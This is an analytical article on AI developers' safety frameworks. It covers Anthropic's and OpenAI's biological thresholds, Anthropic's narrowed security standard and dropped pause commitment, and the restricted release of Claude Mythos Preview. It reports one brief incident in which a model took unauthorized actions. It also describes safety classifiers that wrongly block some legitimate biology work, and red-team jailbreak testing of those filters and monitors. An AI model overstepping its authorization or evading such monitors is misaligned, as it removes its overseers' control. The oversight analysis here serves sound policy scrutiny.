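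OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found none, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. Participants used the product with early versions of its safeguards switched on, so the result is some evidence that the safeguards worked but reveals little about what the model could do without them. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its own trial, which may partly explain why it found a much larger effect.

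None of this proved that ChatGPT Agent had reached High. OpenAI acted because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together move a model past it.

### Why doubt became the trigger

Companies cannot ethically test whether a model enables a novice to make a biological weapon by letting novices try, so they use substitutes such as quizzes, written plans and harmless laboratory problems. A poor result is reassuring, because someone who cannot plan an attack is unlikely to carry one out. A good result is much less conclusive, because a real attack also takes materials, practical skill and persistence. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and the company loses its grounds for reassurance long before it has proof of danger. Better tests take time, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that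 determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

A company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can add safeguards as a precaution or wait for proof that they are needed. Waiting would have been hard to defend when the possible harm was a pandemic. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended the precautionary approach to other developers. OpenAI later explained why it was treating GPT-5-thinking as High in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT Agent.

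A company that adds safeguards when it is unsure of the risk will sometimes add them to a model that was never dangerous. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In the meantime, the company pays for the extra computing power, and the safeguards block some users' legitimate work.

OpenAI published figures on these false alarms. In ChatGPT Agent, a fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer would give dangerous help. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. Only 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous, so about one alarm in three was false. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking some safe requests to missing dangerous ones.

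The proportion of false alarms could be much higher in everyday use, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 84 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would then raise 999 false alarms, more than nine in ten of all its alarms. The 1% and the share of dangerous conversations are invented. Most of the people affected would be biologists, including those working on vaccines. For this reason, Anthropic exempts vetted organizations from some of its filters, and OpenAI planned a similar program for biodefense and the life sciences.

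### Why the safeguards had to be ready

A company that is unsure whether a model needs stronger safeguards can apply them without much delay only if it has already built them. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model, whether or not the model turned out to need it. It developed classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. It then paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It also introduced more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a colleague's authorization, which expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model.

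OpenAI had worked on its biological safeguards for more than a year, but testers still found serious problems. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which reliably get past a model's protections across many different requests. OpenAI fixed all seven before release. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the system depended heavily on one kind of monitoring, but considered the system more resistant to attack than comparable models.

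A company with no safeguards ready would have to hold back its model for months, which gives it a strong reason to resolve any doubt in its own favor. Anthropic was closer to this position with ASL-4, because it had not yet specified the safeguards for that level. Failing to rule out CBRN-4 would therefore have been a much bigger problem than failing to rule out CBRN-3. Anthropic did have evidence that Opus 4 was well short of CBRN-4. The model scored clearly below the threshold on four of six computational biology tests, and an outside expert who questioned it for two days found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. But that was only one expert, and another test had no clear pass mark.

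OpenAI disclosed less about security than about misuse. Its framework required High security controls for a model rated High, but the system card lists several measures against theft without stating whether they meet that standard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, pointed this out and added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

### Anthropic's change to its security standard

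Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The previous version of its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

The term "sophisticated insider" covers more people than it seems to, because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour on such a system therefore qualifies, and the standard no longer requires protection against theft by that engineer.

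Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that theft of the weights adds little to the risk from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the dangers it associates with AI R&D-4 do not depend on theft. The first argument has some force, because a would-be terrorist with a basic science degree is more likely to try to get around a chatbot's safeguards than to recruit an Anthropic engineer to steal the weights.

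But somebody else might steal the model for commercial reasons and pass it on, and amateurs could then use it without any filters. The standard still covers criminal hackers, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, so the exclusion also makes protection against them less certain. Anthropic's rule that a colleague must authorize access reduces this danger, but how much depends on how careful the colleague is. The company has not said how many employees the exclusion covers.

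It is unclear from the public record whether Anthropic followed its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out CBRN-3. If Anthropic reached that point before May 14 with security that met only the new definition, it broke the policy unless it had other interim protections. It may have had them, or it may have reached that point only after the change. Either way, changing the standard so close to the release weakened its value as an advance condition.

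Anthropic did not loosen its capability threshold, and OpenAI had defined High capability three months before it released ChatGPT Agent. The objection that companies redefine their terms to suit a release therefore applies here to what the safeguards had to achieve, not to the test for whether a model needed them.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By May 2025, the policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but left most of the corresponding safeguards to a future update. Anthropic could therefore test whether a model needed ASL-4, but the public could not know most of the safeguards it would apply if one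 did.

### The thresholds in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out AI R&D-4 as well. For Opus 4, it had relied partly on a survey of its own researchers, who all agreed that the model could not do an entry-level colleague's job. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

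Under the 2025 rule, a company that could not show that a model was below the threshold had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus gave readers some of what the threshold would have required, a written account of the risk from a model with the wrong goals, without conceding that Opus 4.6 had reached it.

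Anthropic has since changed the thresholds themselves. Version 3.0 of the policy, in the same month, was a complete rewrite that also removed the commitment to pause. In April, the company clarified that its new AI R&D threshold means doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. In May, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Its later models have therefore faced different tests than Opus 4 did.

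OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity because testers had seen it break through the defenses of real software. No comparable test exists for biological risk, so companies will probably keep making decisions about it without proof.

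## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company argued that pausing while its competitors continued could make the world less safe. It nevertheless paused or delayed training twice before the end of the year.

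### What the earlier policies promised

The 2023 policy already matched AI Safety Levels to models' capabilities. Anthropic wrote that it would therefore "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with those levels. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on how the company abandoned it.

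The 2023 policy had one narrow exception for competitors. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

In October 2024, Anthropic made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor had only passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that this would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would admit how high the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote and made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

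In the main text of version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers who missed the footnote had little reason to think the commitment depended on anyone else.

Anthropic never invoked the exception and instead used its general right to amend the policy. When it published version 3.0, it wrote that no competitor had yet put it in the position the exception described, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for.

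### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.0 contains two lists of safeguards. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second gives the safeguards that every frontier developer should adopt to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for the most dangerous models. For a model that could help a well-funded team create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even such a team could not misuse the model or steal its weights. This would probably take the think tank RAND's Security Level 4, which means protection against theft by states. Anthropic's old policy required that level of security. Under the new one, Anthropic only plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, apply them to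 more uses of the model and warn policymakers about the most likely routes to a weapon. It could therefore run a model that foreign governments would want to steal without security designed to stop them.

Under the recommendations, the developer of a model that could automate AI research should also show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer's controls should restrict even the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test Claude's behavior systematically and fund ambitious research on security. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

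Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are "not hard commitments". The company grades its own progress toward these goals and says it will try not to weaken them simply because it cannot reach them.

Some of these goals are demanding. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, to become at least as good at finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on October 6. Others were easier. By April, Anthropic had met its goal of launching new security research projects simply by starting them, and it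 then replaced this goal with more detailed ones.

Missing a roadmap goal would embarrass Anthropic, but under the old policy the company was supposed to stop training if a safeguard was missing. The roadmap can speed up work that Anthropic already considers feasible, but when a safeguard is harder to build than the next model, it puts less pressure on the company than the old policy did.

### When Anthropic still says it will delay

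An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay development and release. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
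- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until it reduces risk at least as well as they do.

Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it does not commit to delaying in the meantime.

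Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The policy also treats uncertainty differently. In 2025, doubt about a model's capabilities led to stronger safeguards. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how far ahead it is or how careful its competitors are, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

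Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic would pause only in the listed situations. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This creates no obligation, since any company is free to pause, but employees who want a pause can at least cite the sentence.

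Anthropic adopted version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, and it was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2. This version changed the definition of the research threshold, and therefore when the two promises to delay apply. Anthropic's models now cross the threshold if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

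In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Under version 3.4, the acceleration must also appear in the overall pace of progress. If AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old rate and the model would not cross the threshold this way, even though the field would be moving half as fast without AI. Anthropic reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out. But if the shortage ended, progress could accelerate suddenly, and by then the company might have relied on the model for months without any duty to delay. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

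### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat competitors

OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's also let competitors' behavior affect the decision, but in different ways.

| Policy | When competitors matter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the overall risk and lobbies for regulation |
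| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant competitors are demonstrably careful | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it meets the required standard |
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it announces this, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
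| Google DeepMind | Comparable models are already on the market | Google DeepMind takes them into account when it judges whether a risk of misuse is acceptable |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because it depends on a release that has already happened. Anthropic could have invoked its 2024 clause based on a forecast about a competitor's unreleased model. Google DeepMind can consider competitors' models without any triggering event, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much a competitor's model influenced a particular decision.

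OpenAI applies its full safeguards by default and may lower them, while Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises to do more in certain situations. If nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's full safeguards stay in force, but Anthropic's promise to do more never takes effect. OpenAI plans to revise its framework, however, so its clause may not last.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

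Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped gradually loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic made the same argument in June 2026, when it called for an international option to slow or pause AI development. A pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would need several well-resourced developers to agree on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. In a report that same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies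 acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In explaining the change, Anthropic said the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger that it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the evidence stayed ambiguous. For example, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

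Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily would have defeated their purpose.

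Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He considers them a mistake because nobody knew enough about future models to choose the right commitments. A badly chosen commitment can force a company to spend effort on a safeguard that turns out to matter little. Karnofsky prefers ambitious but achievable goals.

Mowshowitz understands Karnofsky to mean that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of a model's weights, even if the model could dramatically accelerate AI research. But Karnofsky says he has written down the circumstances in which he would support a pause by Anthropic alone.

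### Would a pause by one developer reduce the risk?

A hypothetical case with two developers shows when Anthropic's main argument holds. Developer A is fairly careful and adds a risk of catastrophe *a*. Its rival B is less careful and adds a risk *b*. A's safety research and good example cut B's risk by a fraction *s*.

If A continues, the total risk is roughly *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*. (Adding the two is accurate enough when both are small.) If A pauses, its own risk disappears but so does its good influence, and the total is *b*. A pause therefore raises the total risk only if

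*s* × *b* > *a*

Suppose that *a* is 1% and *b* is 4%.

| Share of B's risk that A's work removes | Total risk if A continues | Total risk if A pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% + 3.6% = 4.6% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 1% + 3% = 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1% + 2% = 3% | 4% |

A should pause if its work removes a tenth of B's risk, and continue if it removes half. Nobody has measured what share of other companies' risk Anthropic's work removes. Anthropic's chief executive says in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that he asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is some evidence of influence, but it does not show that Anthropic has removed a quarter of any other company's risk.

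The answer also depends on how dangerous A's own model is. If *a* were 4%, the same as *b*, A's work would have to remove all of B's risk to break even. The argument against pausing is therefore weakest when A cannot make its own model safe, which is when the old policy required a pause. The argument is stronger if the rival is far more reckless. With *a* still at 4% and *b* at 40%, A would again need to remove only a tenth of B's risk.

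The example leaves out A's effect on the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Suppose that A's research cuts B's risk by half, but competition from A makes B hurry, which adds back 30% of the original risk. B's risk then falls by only 20%, so the total risk if A continues is 1% + 3.2% = 4.2%, and pausing becomes slightly safer.

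Other effects could favor continuing. If A paused, its customers and researchers might move to B, which would then have more money and talent to build dangerous models faster.

Williams and Freund think a pause would also be credible evidence that the company took the risks seriously, and that it could prompt governments or competitors to act. Karnofsky thinks others would probably see a pause as a false alarm as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Both could be right, since a company that paused after a well-documented incident would be more convincing than one that paused because it could not interpret its own tests.

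Finally, A could stop building larger models for a while but continue safety research on the ones it has, and so keep much of its influence over B. Anthropic's worry about losing touch with the frontier is reasonable for a pause of several years, but much less so for one of several weeks.

### The cost of admitting that a model is dangerous

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, as Williams and Freund explain, and failing to admit it might have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure inside the company but did not think it had led to unreasonable conclusions.

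This is a problem with any rule that a company applies to itself. Anthropic responded by making the consequences milder. It could have kept the original consequences and removed the conflict of interest by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic seems to accept this for the industry as a whole. Version 3.0 says its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe and whether those arguments were good enough. That would be close to outside approval. But Anthropic has not given any outside body this power over its own models.

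The incentive remains under the new policy. Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and if it declares that one is, it may have to delay that model or obtain an external review.

### The critics and a qualified defense

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to advocate voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

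Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn, and Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and said this showed poor judgment.

Several critics nevertheless agreed with the decision. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet change just before a release. The damage to trust remains, because an advance condition is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had required a pause.

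Mowshowitz also notes that the 2024 exception allowed Anthropic to follow a careless competitor across a dangerous threshold, while the new policy allows it to cross first unless one of the situations in the policy's appendix applies. He fears that pointing to less careful competitors could become an excuse for almost any release, and that other companies will be less willing to make sacrifices for safety if Anthropic is unwilling to.

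Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern with TIME. Under the old policy, a new capability could trigger a response. Without such a trigger, he said, danger might grow so gradually that no single moment would cause alarm. But he welcomed the public roadmap and the emphasis on reporting risks openly.

Anthropic also judges for itself, with some checks, whether it has a lead, whether its competitors are careful and whether its model is highly capable. If it relies partly on the argument that it adds little to existing risks, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they can act only on the evidence they receive.

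Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They agree that competition is a real problem, and they think being honest about constraints is better than maintaining a commitment the company would not honor. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the new roadmap and risk reports, because the old policy had left the higher safety levels largely undefined.

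Their support has conditions. They worry that other companies will use the change to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

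### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI, a major competitor, had already disclosed a similar pause. Both companies paused in response to specific incidents, although Anthropic had considered a pause too much to promise in advance.

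This did not satisfy the company's critics. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the withdrawn commitment to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

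On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) presents some of the accompanying proposals as an attempt to address critics' concerns about self-improving AI. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and had already moved dozens.

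Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The shorter period fits the company's general position that it can do only part of what it recommends until others have to do the same.

Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he wants legislation that would slow it by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety has improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would closely resemble Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would bind every developer.

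Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the November delay. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong about the company if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count as an extended period, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

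## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from general release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations for defensive security work, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic published a 244-page system card the same day, its first for a model that was not commercially available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a version of an even stronger model to the public.

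### How Anthropic made the decision

Section 1.2 of the system card describes the sequence of events. Early training results suggested that the model would be very capable in general. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The review found no reason to stop, and internal use began on February 24. Tests then showed that the model could, without human help, find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them. Because of these findings, Anthropic decided to give the model to a small number of partners. Many of them had already used it for several weeks by the announcement.

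A footnote states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

None of these categories covers cyberattacks. Version 2.2 of the policy had no threshold for them. Version 3.0, which took effect the day internal use began, removed the policy's references to cyber operations. The policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release a model that the company considered too dangerous to release.

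This is a good argument for leaving room for judgment, because a list of conditions covers only the dangers that people expected or thought most pressing when they wrote it. But Anthropic's judgment in April did not bind Anthropic or anyone else. Section 1.2 does not specify what level of cyber capability would lead the company to make the same choice again. A company under more commercial pressure could have released the model after seeing the same results. OpenAI had cybersecurity thresholds, but it also had to rely on judgment when GPT-6 Astra approached the higher one.

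### How capable the model was

Anthropic's announcement of the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

In June, Anthropic published results for the Preview, its successor Mythos 5, and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's most capable public model before then.

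| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Progress toward full attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Complete attacks using flaws in Firefox 147 | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The models reproduce flaws about equally well, but some are much better than others at turning them into attacks. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so an attack that succeeded in the test would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

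The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, AISI gave the models access to the networks at the start, and nobody was defending the networks.

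### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Describing unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company had them in April.

Disclosure was harder where trade secrets were involved. Anthropic's models had been improving at a fairly steady rate, but the rate leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on how the company divided the period. This raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is one of the dangers its policy covers. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, but said this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were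 sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers cannot check the claim themselves.

### Who received access

Project Glasswing is an example of staged access. Eleven partners joined Anthropic at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

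They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Automatic monitors checked for prohibited uses, such as building computer worms, and for riskier work that could serve either attack or defense. They did not block anything, because blocking would have removed abilities the partners needed. Safety therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse quickly.

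On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### What defenders gained from the delay

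A flaw is most dangerous when attackers know about it and the software's owner does not. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without good safeguards. The partners were supposed to use the time before then to find and fix as many flaws as possible.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on May 22, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

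Fixing the flaws was much slower, as Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws in them. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62.4% were serious. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the total is:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or roughly 2% of the estimated total. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes had probably gone uncounted. But some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

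By convention, developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Only 63 days passed between the announcement of Project Glasswing and the release of the public model, so the model's safeguards had to keep attackers from using it to exploit flaws that defenders had not yet fixed.

### The release of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two models are the same underneath, but Mythos 5 has no cybersecurity filters.

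The company's main reason was that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". It had said on May 22 that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on June 2 that it had "yet to develop" them.

Fable 5 has a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A user who asks for help with a cyberattack should therefore get no more than Opus 4.8 could already provide, so Fable 5 adds little risk as long as the filters work. The filters also cover most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI models. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

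In support of the release, Anthropic reported that outsiders offered rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester made harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, and nobody was trying to evade them. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks completely preventing such attacks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch, and now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect them.

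Anthropic could hardly have built these safeguards in the week after June 2. It may have been waiting for test results or have accepted less precise filters than it wanted. On June 2, it had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. A week later, it admitted that Fable 5's filters were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Because Anthropic had not published a standard for the safeguards to meet, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had lowered its requirements.

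Anthropic did have some written conditions for cyber risk by then, in the separate framework it uses to comply with regulation. The higher of that framework's two tiers describes a model that can carry out cyber operations entirely on its own and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier but again went further than its rules required by adding the extra filters.

The filters would not help if someone stole the model. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

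Access has since widened, apart from an interruption in June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* noted that the US government ordered the suspension of both models that month. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 lets ordinary users do some searching for vulnerabilities. In October, the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners to one of them.

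### Was the danger exaggerated?

Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, found that some of these comparisons used an early version of the Preview and others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index, the version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

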